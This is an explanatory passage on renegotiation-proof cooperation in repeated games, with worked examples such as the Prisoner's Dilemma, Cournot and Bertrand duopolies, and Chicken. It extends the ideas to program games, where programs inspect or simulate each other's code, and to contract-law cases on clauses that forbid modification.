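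To average such payoffs, the players have to switch between action pairs over time, in an order that never leaves both of them with worse prospects than at another date. Farrell and Maskin assumed that a suitable pair would always be available. In Günther's counterexample, reaching that pair would require the players to coordinate their randomising, but the model only lets them randomise independently. The error does not affect mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players produce it by repeating a single pair of actions.

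### Games in which renegotiation limits cooperation

Farrell and Maskin point out that the Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually favourable to renegotiation-proof punishment, because the injured player can hold the offender to its minimax payoff and, in the same round, get more than it could from any individually rational agreement. In many games, carrying out a severe punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff.

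One of their examples is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms' combined profit is highest, at 1, when they produce 1 in total. If they could not renegotiate, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any split of that profit that gave each of them something. The weak condition requires each firm to get more than one ninth.

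To see where the ninth comes from, suppose firm 2's agreed profit is 8/9 and firm 1 has cheated. Firm 1 is supposed to stop producing for a while. Firm 2 wants to flood the market so that firm 1 gains little by refusing to stop, but firm 2 must still earn 8/9. The most it can produce is 4/3, which it sells at a price of 2/3. If firm 1 refuses to stop, its best choice is to produce 1/3, which lowers the price to 1/3 and earns firm 1 a profit of 1/9.

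A more unequal agreement fails. If firm 2 were entitled to 0.95, it could produce only about 1.22 during the punishment without earning less than that. Firm 1 could then earn about 0.15 by refusing to stop producing, three times the 0.05 it gets for complying.

The strong condition is even stricter and requires each firm to get more than a quarter of the profit. In this game, every continuation of a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium between very patient firms must be efficient, so total output must stay at 1 even during a punishment. Even if firm 2 produces all of it, firm 1 can earn a quarter by adding output of 1/2. An equal division passes both tests, so renegotiation limits how unequally the firms can split the profit but doesn't prevent collusion.

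Punishing a competitor is harder in a Bertrand duopoly, where firms set prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. If the punishing firm charges a known price and makes a profit, the offender can undercut it slightly and take nearly all of that profit. The punishing firm therefore has to randomise its price. Farrell and Maskin calculate that collusion is then weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets almost a third of the profit. If the firms are patient enough, no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists.

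In one of their games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out cooperation altogether. The game is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which a win gives 1 and a loss or tie gives 0. Randomising evenly gives each player one third on average. Taking turns to win would give each a half, but neither player can punish the other profitably. If the punisher's most likely action has probability m, the punisher wins with probability at most m, while the offender can win with probability m by choosing the action that beats that one.

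Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost all two-player games with finitely many actions have an efficient and weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when the players are patient enough. In the exceptions, a slight change to the payoffs is enough to produce one.

An efficient equilibrium may not be the one a particular player wants. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) study an expert who knows the facts and repeatedly advises a decision-maker who does not, such as a civil servant advising a minister. The minister would like honest advice and complete freedom to act on it, and could threaten to ignore a dishonest expert for ever. The threat is subgame-perfect, but carrying it out hurts both sides, so after a lie both would prefer to resume honest communication.

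A penance cannot sustain this outcome, because it would have to give the minister at least the agreed payoff, which is already the highest possible. Only one action is best for the minister in each situation, so the punishment would have to lead to the same actions as the agreement, and the expert would lose nothing. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that the minister cannot even get close to this payoff. The minister can get the best achievable payoff by receiving honest advice and choosing a compromise between what the minister and the expert want.

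Farrell and Maskin analyze only two-player games. Their results extend mathematically to more players, but they doubt that their definitions are right for larger groups, because some of the players could renegotiate without the rest.

### A known last round

All these results are for games without a fixed end. Benoit and Krishna studied finitely repeated games by working backwards from the last round. At each stage they kept only plans that the players would not jointly replace, given what the players would accept later. According to Farrell and Maskin, they found that as the number of rounds grows, the remaining plans give either a single pair of average payoffs or only efficient ones.

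The finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leaves only one outcome, because players defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier round, just as they do with a fixed deadline. Ray's two-round game also leaves only one outcome, but that is because the players would always agree on the better equilibrium of the last round.

In a two-round version of Chicken, the players would not so easily agree to cancel a punishment. Suppose there is no discounting and both players can see a coin toss. They plan to yield in the first round and let the coin decide who dares in the second, which gives each of them 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 on average. If one player dares in the first round, it has to yield in the second and gets 4 + 1 = 5. The injured player gets 4 in the second round, more than the 2.5 it would expect from the coin, so it has no reason to go back to the original plan. A last round can therefore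 support a threat if its equilibria favour different players.

### Accepting a punishment that hurts both sides

Pearce proposed a different concept in 1987 and later developed it with Abreu and with Stacchetti. It allows a punishment that is worse for both players than returning to cooperation. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, an equilibrium fails Pearce's test only if the players could move to another self-contained set of plans in which even the worst plan is better for both.

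The reasoning is that players who cancel a punishment must consider what will deter cheating later. If cooperation always needs a threat of a certain severity, they cannot object to that threat and expect to keep cooperating. They can only object to a punishment harsher than necessary.

Suppose that the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always have to act alike, so neither can do penance alone, and that they can toss a coin to decide how long to defect. To deter cheating, the punishment has to leave each of them with an average of at most 5 − 2/δ, or about 2.8 when δ is 0.9. Permanent mutual defection fails Pearce's test because it is worth only 1 to each. A punishment worth 2.8 to each passes that test but fails Farrell and Maskin's weak test, because the same equilibrium also contains cooperation worth 3 to each.

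Farrell and Maskin's concept lets players forgive an offence and still believe they would punish the next one, whereas under Pearce's, players who forgive now must expect to forgive in the same circumstances later. The loss that renegotiation causes under Pearce's concept disappears as players become more patient.

### Fines

Players who can pay each other have more ways to compensate the injured side. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study games in which each player receives money every round and can give some or all of it to the other. If these amounts are large enough and the players are patient enough, a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists. As patience increases, the payoffs such equilibria can support approach the full range of efficient, individually rational payoffs. Fines thus solve the existence problem in the Bertrand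 duopoly.

Money also changes which punishments are efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a round of penance gives the offender 0 points and the injured player 5, for a total one point lower than mutual cooperation. If points could change hands, both players would be better off if they cooperated and the offender paid the other 2.5 points, leaving the offender with 0.5 and the injured player with 5.5.

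However, the players cannot rely on such fines alone. An offender could refuse to pay and defect against its cooperating partner, which would earn it 5. If every punishment consisted of cooperation plus a fine, each player could secure 5 in every round this way, so each would have to get at least 5 for complying. The two would then need at least 10 between them, but mutual cooperation produces only 6. Baliga and Evans use this argument to show that the punishment must involve some inefficiency unless the efficient actions are already an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

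In Baliga and Evans's equilibrium, the punishment begins with one inefficient round, in which the players use actions that are bad for the offender, who also pays a fine. They then return to the efficient actions, but on terms that favour the injured player until someone cheats again. Baliga and Evans mention the objection that an offender might feel unfairly treated and refuse to pay, even if refusing lowers its own payoff. They answer that players in the model care only about their own payoffs, and that the offender broke an agreement it had entered voluntarily.

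Their results are for very patient players. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) also lets players exchange money in each round and characterises the payoffs for all discount factors under several definitions of renegotiation-proofness.

### What happens if a player refuses to renegotiate

Farrell and Maskin, and Bernheim and Ray, assume in their definitions that players who would both gain from a new plan will find it and adopt it without any loss of payoff. They do not describe the negotiation itself. Other economists have asked what a player could expect after rejecting or accepting a proposal.

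Farrell and Maskin summarise two early models that rely on a social norm that survives renegotiation. In DeMarzo's model, any player can insist at any time on going back to the original plan, so a new plan works only if everyone involved also gains from it at every later stage. In Asheim's model, accepting forgiveness can be risky. Suppose player 2 agrees not to punish player 1. Player 2 can then cheat while player 1 cooperates, and afterwards insist on restoring the norm. Player 2 would escape punishment because both players failed to carry out the original punishment, and the norm prescribes no penalty when both deviate at once. Player 1 can foresee this and may prefer to take the punishment.

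Safronov and Strulovici make negotiation part of the game. At the end of each round, one player may get a chance to propose a plan for future play, which the other accepts or rejects. If the second player accepts a plan that is an equilibrium, they carry it out, so the players cannot protect a punishment by ignoring all proposals. But they can follow a norm that rewards a player for rejecting a proposal and gives the proposer nothing for making it.

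Suppose a punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 1.1 to each player, and player 1 proposes a return to cooperation, worth 3 to each. Under the norm, if player 2 refuses, the players switch to a plan worth about 4.27 to player 2 and 1.1 to player 1. Player 2 therefore refuses, and player 1 gains nothing by proposing. The players would not agree to cancel the reward for refusing because it is efficient, meaning that any change that helped player 1 would hurt player 2.

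Safronov and Strulovici find that, when players are patient and can make proposals often, a pair of payoffs survives renegotiation if each player gets more than its minimax payoff and more than it would get from the other player's favourite outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's favourite outcome gives a player 0, which is below its minimax payoff of 1, so renegotiation adds no limit beyond the minimax condition.

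In the battle of the sexes with simultaneous choices, each player gets 1 from the other's favourite outcome, and the minimax payoff is two thirds. Without renegotiation, patient players could sustain any feasible payoffs above two thirds, but Safronov and Strulovici's rules require each player to get more than 1. Their concept is stricter here than the weak condition, which allows the players to repeat the randomised equilibrium of the one-shot game for ever, although it gives each of them only two thirds.

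In 2013, Miller and Watson also modelled the bargaining explicitly and let the players pay each other. Safronov and Strulovici note that Miller and Watson assume limits on what can happen when the players disagree, which leads to a very different analysis of punishments.

Whether a harsh punishment survives an offer to cancel it thus depends on whether the players treat the offer as an offence. Safronov and Strulovici compare such an offer to a bribe. Both parties to a bribe might gain, but a person who reports one can expect a reward, and whoever offered it can expect a penalty. Farrell and Maskin's players have no convention of treating offers as offences, and two people who want to end a damaging quarrel may not have one either. Experiments can test how people respond to such offers.

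Kivinen and Kuzmics report that researchers mostly agree a plan must be at least weakly renegotiation-proof, but not on what else to require. Safronov and Strulovici dispute even the weak condition, because their model contains stable norms that fail it. This dispute does not affect the penance in the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the players cannot exchange money. Each of its continuations is efficient, so a proposal that would help one player would hurt the other, who would reject it without needing a reward.

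## Applying the joint test to programs that can be resubmitted

In repeated play, a player who deviates from the agreement has already collected 5 points by the time the players discuss cancelling the punishment. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, punishes a deviation in the same move, so a deviating program never collects the 5 points if CliqueBot reads it correctly. Cancelling the punishment does much less damage here than in repeated play, but it can still undermine a punishment clause if the program reading the code sometimes misses a deviation, or if the deviator can demand better terms for returning to cooperation.

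A limited search found no formal definition of a renegotiation-proof program equilibrium. The closest work is *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which studies programs with a built-in renegotiation routine and assumes that other programs do not treat them worse for having one. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) uses a renegotiation-proofness condition, but for players who commit to demands instead of submitting programs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes to code after inspection as one of the difficulties for program equilibrium.

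The calculations below are therefore original illustrations, not published results. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma table and assume that owners care only about their expected points and can resubmit for free.

### Why a return to cooperation does not reward the deviator

Suppose the owners have agreed to submit CliqueBot, but player 2 submits a program that always defects. Both owners read the programs and can each resubmit once before the computer sets the payoffs. As in repeated play, both gain by cancelling the punishment, since each gets 3 instead of 1 if they both submit CliqueBot.

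The difference is what player 2 has gained by then. The table compares player 2's payoffs with the totals from the repeated game with δ = 0.9.

| What player 2 does | Total in repeated play | Payoff in the program game |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 30 | 3 |
| Deviates and takes the punishment | 14 | 1 |
| Deviates and is forgiven at once | 32 | 3 |

In the program game, player 2 neither gains nor loses by deviating if it is certain that player 1 will forgive it. Without forgiveness, it loses 2 points by deviating, which leaves some margin for error. Certain forgiveness removes that margin, so even a small chance of some extra benefit would tempt player 2 to deviate. A small loss from resubmitting, or a small risk that the talks fail, would be enough to deter it.

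Farrell and Maskin's weak condition gives the same answer once it is adapted to resubmission. Suppose both owners plan to submit CliqueBot at every opportunity, whatever either side submitted before. Neither owner can gain by submitting anything else at the last opportunity, and earlier submissions do not affect the payoffs, so the plan is subgame-perfect. Following the plan is worth 3 to each owner whenever they still have a chance to submit, so no continuation is worse for both than another, and the plan is weakly renegotiation-proof. The owners get 1 each only if one of them deviates at the last opportunity, when it is too late to renegotiate.

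The same plan works in Chicken with the exact-match program, as long as both owners make their last submission at the same time. Otherwise player 2 could first lock in a program that dares, and player 1 would then yield while player 2 dares.

### When the reader can miss a deviation

Suppose a check before the programs run catches a deviation by player 2 with probability c. If the check misses the deviation, player 1's program cooperates and player 2 gets 5. If the check catches it, the owners return to mutual cooperation with probability r, and player 2 gets 3. Otherwise both programs defect and player 2 gets 1. Assume for now that the check never flags a cooperative program as hostile.

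By deviating, player 2 expects

5(1 − c) + c[3r + 1(1 − r)] = 5 − c(4 − 2r).

Complying gives it 3, so the clause deters it only if c is at least 1/(2 − r).

| Chance of forgiveness, r | Lowest chance of detection that deters, c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 |

A check that works half the time is enough if the owner never forgives, but the check must be perfect if the owner always forgives. With certain forgiveness, the deviator gains 2 points when the check fails and loses nothing when it succeeds.

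Further chances to resubmit make this worse. Suppose the check catches 90% of deviations, player 1 always forgives, and each new program gets a separate check. If player 2 deviates once and complies after being caught, its expected payoff is 3.2. If it can try up to n times before it has to comply, its expected payoff is 5 − 2cⁿ, or about 4.3 for ten attempts. An owner who intends to forgive therefore needs a limit on resubmissions or a rule that it will forgive only once.

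Checks can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, describes a program that simulates its opponent playing against a program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in this test, the program cooperates in the real game. A hostile program can defeat the test by checking whether its opponent's move depends on whom it is playing. The unconditional cooperator's move does not, so the hostile program cooperates in the test and then defects in the real game.

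The post's next design inspects the opponent's code instead. It replaces the opponent's simulations of the inspecting program with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code could still defect. This design approves a program called BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result. BudgetBot defects if it runs out of time, which can happen in the real game but not in the edited copy. The design also rejects an exact copy of itself, which would have cooperated, because the copy contains no simulation to replace.

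Suppose each owner can always change how its program acts without changing what the other program can observe, and the owners do not randomise over programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcomes of the program game are then those of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The first condition can hold when programs are tested, because if player 1 sees only how player 2's program behaves on certain test inputs, player 2 can make it behave differently on every other input.

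Duclaux and colleagues' experiments cover the cases in between, using eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, and cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

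When the programs required a probability of at least 0.8 and the information came from comparing the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population reached full cooperation in simulations where higher-scoring programs became more common. Programs that required a probability of only 0.5 could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14 or higher, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

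These numbers depend on the choice of programs and on how Duclaux and colleagues fill in a few match-ups whose outcomes rest on an unsolved problem in logic. If they fill them in the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The experiments use a transparency measure different from c and do not let owners resubmit, so they support the general point that cooperation requires programs to read each other well enough, but they do not test the formula above.

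### Deviating to get better terms

The calculations so far assume that forgiveness means going back to 3 points each, but both owners would prefer any agreement that gives each of them more than 1 to carrying out the punishment. Before player 2 deviates, the owners have nothing to bargain over, because any change from (3, 3) that helps one of them hurts the other. Once player 2 submits a hostile program, each owner will get only 1 without an agreement, so player 2 can ask for more than 3.

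Suppose player 2 makes player 1 a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Player 2 proposes a lottery. With probability two thirds, player 2's program defects while player 1's cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. Player 1 expects 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as it would get by refusing. Player 2 expects 5 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33. If player 2 slightly lowers the chance of defection, player 1 strictly prefers to accept.

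Player 1 cooperates whatever the result of the lottery, so only player 2's program has to randomise. Since each side gets at least 1, the owners can enforce the deal with the kind of programs Tennenholtz constructs.

If player 1 makes the only offer, it can propose the reverse lottery and leave player 2 with 1. Suppose player 2 makes the offer with probability b and player 1 makes it otherwise. By deviating, player 2 expects

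13b/3 + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 10b/3.

Player 2 gets 3 by complying, so it doesn't gain from deviating if b, its probability of making the offer, is at most 0.6. If both players are equally likely to make the offer, player 2 expects about 2.67 from deviating and prefers to comply. If it has more bargaining power and makes the offer 80% of the time, it expects about 3.67 and prefers to deviate.

A clause usually has to deter both owners. If each owner's chance of making the offer stays the same whoever deviated, both chances have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the owners can also transfer points to each other, they could cooperate for a total of 6, and whoever made the offer could keep 5. A deviator with chance b of making the offer would then expect 1 + 4b, so the clause would deter both owners only if their chances were exactly equal.

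Bargaining power and imperfect reading also worsen each other's effect on deterrence. If the check detects a deviation with probability c and the owners always bargain afterwards, without transfers, deterrence requires c ≥ 1/(2 − 5b/3). Two equally powerful owners therefore need a check that detects about 86% of deviations.

The idea that bargaining power can determine how much cooperation survives comes from work on repeated games. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson assume that negotiating players each get what they would have had without an agreement, plus a fixed share of the gain from agreeing. They let the players transfer money and show that the size of these shares can strongly affect the combined payoff. They point out that bargaining power has no role in the older renegotiation-proofness literature, because players there act the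 same way whether or not they have reached an agreement and so never have a surplus to divide.

In Miller and Watson's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a disagreement can be worse for one player than for the other. The players can expect one of them to defect while the other cooperates until they next reach an agreement, which gives the defector a strong bargaining position. Which player defects can depend on earlier play. Under CliqueBot's clause, by contrast, the deviator and the injured side both get 1 if the talks fail, so the clause does not weaken the deviator's bargaining position.

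Judging a clause also requires asking who would make which proposals. In the model in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), players can punish a deviation by vetoing a proposal. If the proposer has to make a particular proposal, it is enough to check that the others would veto it, but if the proposer can redesign it, we also have to check that it would not do better with a different one. The same applies to a deviator that can choose its own terms for returning to cooperation.

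### Clauses that react to rewrites

An exact-match clause punishes even harmless rewrites, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. Forgiveness is useful here because resubmission lets the owners repair an accident. But they still have to agree on which version to use. If each copies the other's current text, they will swap versions and fail to match again.

A clause can avoid this problem by responding to what the other program does instead of how its text looks. Critch and colleagues' proof-based program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), accepts any rewrite that leaves a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its c in the earlier calculation is 1. It may still fail to recognise a cooperative program.

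The opposite design, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Whether it catches a deviation depends on how long a proof it can consider. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates and gets 0, because the proof does not fit. Critch and colleagues expect a limit of a billion characters to be more than enough. But Duclaux and colleagues prove, for their proof system, that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC while DUPOC defects, whatever length limit the two programs share. An owner who chooses the lenient clause can therefore lose to one who chooses the strict clause.

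Some rewrites that look harmless can cause trouble for a proof-based clause. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It checks for CUPOD by searching for a proof, and cooperates if the search fails. It cooperates with DUPOC, but to verify this, DUPOC has to prove that the program's search will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within DUPOC's limit. If it cannot, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it. A cautious owner should therefore avoid making its program's cooperation depend on a failed search.

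Simulation-based clauses also ignore harmless edits because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, they treat two programs the same way if the programs behave the same way. Simulation also works on programs that are too complicated for proofs, such as large neural networks. But it can fail to show whom to punish. In one of their three-player games, player 1 should punish whichever of the other two defects. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues solve this with programs that simulate all the players through a series of imaginary earlier rounds, using a shared source of random numbers to keep the simulations consistent.

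A dated log of earlier versions gives similar information about resubmissions. If both current programs defect, the log shows which owner broke the agreement first, which can't be determined from the current code alone. A clause can use the log to treat a first offence differently from a response to one, or to forgive one deviation but not the next. The log has to come from the computer that accepts the programs, because an owner could delete anything stored in its own code.

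Suppose player 1's program has a grudge clause, which uses the record to defect against any owner that has ever submitted a hostile program. If the clause survived, r would be 0, and a check that worked half the time would be good enough. But suppose player 2 deviates, then submits an ordinary CliqueBot and freezes it. Player 1 gets 1 if it keeps the grudge and 3 if it switches to an ordinary CliqueBot. It would switch without needing any agreement, so the clause fails the one-sided test even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

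A clause might instead use the record to decide which offers to accept. In Safronov and Strulovici's model of explicit proposals, the same cooperative proposal may be acceptable at the start of the game but not after a deviation. A program could accept an unequal agreement if the other owner has a clean record, but accept only a return to (3, 3) if the other owner has deviated. This would remove the benefit of deviating for leverage, provided the program's own owner left the clause in place. But if that owner faced a final offer worth slightly more than 1, they would gain by removing the clause and accepting.

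### Rules against rewriting

Adding an instruction that forbids any change to the punishment clause does not solve these problems, because the instruction is part of the program and the owner can delete it. The owner can also delete a second instruction that protects the first, and so on for every further instruction. Conditional promises such as "I will not rewrite if you do not" do not end this regress either. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that commitments that depend on other players' commitments form a recursive and potentially infinite set.

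Judges have faced the same problem with contracts. In a New York case of 1919, Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." The UK Supreme Court considered the question in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock Advertising rented a London office from MWB under an agreement that required any changes to be in writing and signed by both sides. It fell more than £12,000 behind on its fees, and the trial judge found that an MWB employee had agreed by telephone to let it pay later. MWB nevertheless locked Rock out and sued for the money.

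The Court of Appeal held that the two sides had agreed to drop the requirement that changes be in writing when they agreed to new terms on the telephone. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and found for MWB. Lord Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, held that parties can bind themselves to make future changes only in a certain form. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties could drop the requirement orally, but had not done so merely by agreeing on a new payment schedule without mentioning the requirement.

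Both judgments let the two sides remove the requirement together, as long as they do so in writing. The law can make a change slower and easier to prove, but it does not stop a change that both parties want. Lord Briggs contrasts such clauses with requirements imposed by statute, which only the legislature can remove. For programs, the computer that accepts submissions can play a similar role to the legislature. If it rejects all new versions after a deadline, neither owner can get around the rule by editing its own code. If its operator will reopen submissions whenever both owners ask, the owners can still cancel the punishment together.

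Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, observe that theories of self-enforcing agreements usually ignore the players' ability to change the rules. They handle the regress differently, with norms that specify how players should react to proposed rule changes as well as to each other's actions, so no separate rules about changing the rules are needed. In *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018), norms that can survive such challenges may still be inefficient, even if the players can challenge them very often. How inefficient they can be depends on how much the players' interests conflict.

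A contract can also discourage renegotiation without forbidding it. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) starts from courts' general refusal to enforce a ban on renegotiation. In its main example, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it pays more for good results. Once the worker has chosen how hard to try, both sides would prefer to replace the risky bonus with steadier pay. But a worker who expected this would have less reason to try hard.

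Their solution works as follows:

1. The employer offers the worker new terms.
2. The worker can secretly report the offer to the original contract, which then tosses a coin and shows only the worker the result.
3. One result improves the worker's terms under the original contract, and the other makes them worse.
4. The worker accepts the employer's offer only if the coin toss went badly.

The original contract reveals the messages and the coin toss only if it is carried out, so the employer cannot see the result or adjust its offer to it. Attar and colleagues show that this makes renegotiation too expensive to attempt. They have written a working example as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

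Applying this design to program games would require changing the usual rules. If each program can read everything about the other, nothing stays secret during the talks, so the computer would have to hide the coin toss until the programs run. It would also have to stop the injured owner, who corresponds to the worker, from unilaterally replacing the whole program, because the design protects the contract only against changes that need both sides' consent.

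### Which version is final

Since owners can rewrite any rule they control, the outcome depends on what happens at the last opportunity to do so. Attar and colleagues recall an argument by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole that if the parties have a limited number of rounds to renegotiate, all the bargaining happens in the last one. Likewise, if a deviator demands 13/3 early on but player 1 knows it will make the last offer, player 1 can refuse and later demand 13/3 for itself. The probability b in the earlier calculation should therefore measure the chance of making the last offer rather than of speaking first.

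A player can make the last offer even if the other player makes the last rewrite. Suppose player 2 freezes a program that always defects unless player 1's program is certain to cooperate with it, in which case it defects with a probability just below two thirds. Player 1 can still rewrite its own program as often as it likes, but it can no longer persuade player 2 to change anything. It gets slightly more than 1 if its program is certain to cooperate and at most 1 otherwise. Player 2 has made the last offer by giving up its own chance to rewrite, and player 1 gets the worse deal despite having more freedom to change its code.

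## Writing a clause that the injured side prefers to keep

A penance works in repeated play because the injured side gains from carrying it out. A single encounter has no later round for a penance, but a lottery can take its place.

### A penance for a single encounter

The following clause is an original illustration, not a published result. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma table and assumes owners care only about their expected points and can resubmit for free. Suppose player 2 is the deviator.

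1. Both owners agree to submit programs that contain the clause. If neither deviates, the programs cooperate.
2. If player 2 submits a hostile program, player 1's program defects against it, and against any later program from player 2 that does not accept the penance.
3. To accept, player 2 submits a program that cooperates with player 1's as long as player 1's program contains the agreed lottery.
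4. When neither owner can rewrite any more, the computer draws a random number. With probability q, player 1's program defects, and otherwise it cooperates.

The deviator expects 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q, and the injured side expects 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q.

| Probability q | Deviator | Injured side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

If the deviator refuses the penance, both sides defect and each get a payoff of 1, so it will accept any q up to two thirds. Setting q just below two thirds makes accepting strictly better for the deviator than refusing.

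At two thirds, the lottery deters as strongly as mutual defection because the deviator gets 1 either way, so a check on the programs still has to catch only half of all deviations. But the lottery gives the two owners about 5.33 points in total, compared with 2 under mutual defection. The injured side would lose 1.33 points by forgiving the deviator. Unless the owners can transfer points, no other outcome would give one of them more without giving the other less, so they have no reason to cancel the penance together.

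A better check allows a milder penance. If the check catches a deviation with probability c, the clause deters when q is at least 2(1 − c)/(3c). This minimum is about 0.22 when c is 0.75 and 0.07 when c is 0.9. A low q is useful because an owner who deviates by accident loses 3q points.

In Chicken, the deviator yields, and the injured side dares with probability q and otherwise yields too. The deviator would accept even q = 1, because it gets 1 from yielding to a darer and 0 from a collision. The lottery does not help against a frozen program that dares, because the injured owner would rather yield than collide.

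The clause has three requirements:

- **A random draw that neither owner controls, or a way to transfer points.** The draw has to come after the last rewrite, because a deviator who knew it was about to get 0 would switch to defecting and get 1. If the owners can transfer points, they would both prefer a fine. They could cooperate for a total of 6, and the deviator could pay 2, leaving it with 1 and the injured side with 5.
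- **A record of the deviation, kept by the computer that accepts the programs.** At q = 2/3 the injured side gains 1.33 from an offence, so an owner has a reason to invent one. Under CliqueBot, a false accusation would cost the accuser 2 points.
- **An injured side that can refuse a counter-offer.** Like the grudge clause, the penance fails if the deviator freezes an ordinary CliqueBot, because the injured owner would rather submit CliqueBot too. In repeated play the deviator would still owe the penance in the next round.

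The clause is in effect a final offer that the injured owner writes in advance. It passes the joint test but fails the one-sided test against a deviator who can make a later offer and freeze it.

### When a group has to punish

With more than two parties, a deviator can also try to split the group meant to punish it. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, begin with a firm whose two workers will both quit if it fails to pay either of them. The firm has a reason to secretly offer each worker a separate deal.

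In their main model, every pair of players in a community meets at random times. At each meeting the two players can renegotiate, and then each decides how much effort to make for the other. Effort leaves the player who makes it worse off, but the partner gains more than that player loses.

If everyone sees what happens at every meeting, renegotiation does not reduce the effort the community can sustain. A deviator has to make full effort at its next meeting while its partner makes none. All the other pairs keep cooperating, and afterwards the deviator and its partner do too. Any of the other players might be the partner who benefits from the punishment, so none of them gains by waiving it.

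This penance is not possible if players see only their own meetings, because most of the group does not know who deviated. Economists usually rely on contagion here, meaning that anyone who sees a deviation stops making an effort for any partner, so cooperation collapses throughout the community. But any two players who both know cooperation has broken down would gain by secretly resuming it between themselves.

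Ali and colleagues therefore require that no pair can find a deal that both know is better for both. They construct a milder form of contagion that meets this condition. A player who has seen a deviation withholds effort from each partner only once. If one of the two withheld effort first, that player does penance. If both withheld it at the same meeting, they return to cooperating at the level that two players could sustain on their own.

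The table applies their formulas to an invented example. Effort x lowers an agent's own payoff by x² and raises its partner's by x + x². All future meetings with one partner together count as much as one meeting now. Each number is the highest effort that the arrangement supports.

| Arrangement | 5 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair relies on its own threats | 1 | 1 |
| Players see only their own meetings and can make secret deals | 1.5 | 18.2 |
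| Players see only their own meetings and cannot make deals | 1.7 | 18.7 |
| Everyone sees every meeting, with or without deals | 4 | 99 |

The possibility of secret deals lowers effort by about 14% among five players and 3% among a hundred. Ali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss approaches zero as the community grows, under a condition on how the benefits of effort increase. A deviator in a larger group has more partners to lose, which outweighs the milder punishment from each one.

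Secret deals do no harm when one employer deals with many workers who can warn each other. Only the employer has to fear punishment by the whole group, so each worker can resume the relationship on terms that leave the employer with no net gain, such as a period of wages without work.

Earlier studies were more pessimistic. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that a medieval merchant guild could struggle to maintain an embargo against a ruler, because individual merchants would gain by trading with him. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of punishment. The earlier work assumed that a merchant and a ruler would trade on symmetric terms if they broke the embargo, while a penance requires the deviator to accept worse terms than the other side in order to return.

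These players choose effort at repeated meetings and do not submit code, so the results apply to programs only by analogy. The results suggest giving every owner access to the same log of submissions, so that one owner could collect the penance while the others kept cooperating. If a deviator can show each owner a different version of its code, the owners are in the weaker position of players who see only their own meetings.

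### Why courts let parties change a contract

Owners might also try to protect a clause by banning renegotiation, but Cardozo remarked in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919) that a clause forbidding change can itself be changed. The New York Courts publish the full opinion.

Guggenheim had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in a similar business unless the company waived the ban in writing. Beatty and a partner bought some nearby claims, which the company later decided it needed. Its president and general manager had known about Beatty's share and consented to it, but apparently only orally. The company claimed his profits on the ground that there was no written waiver.

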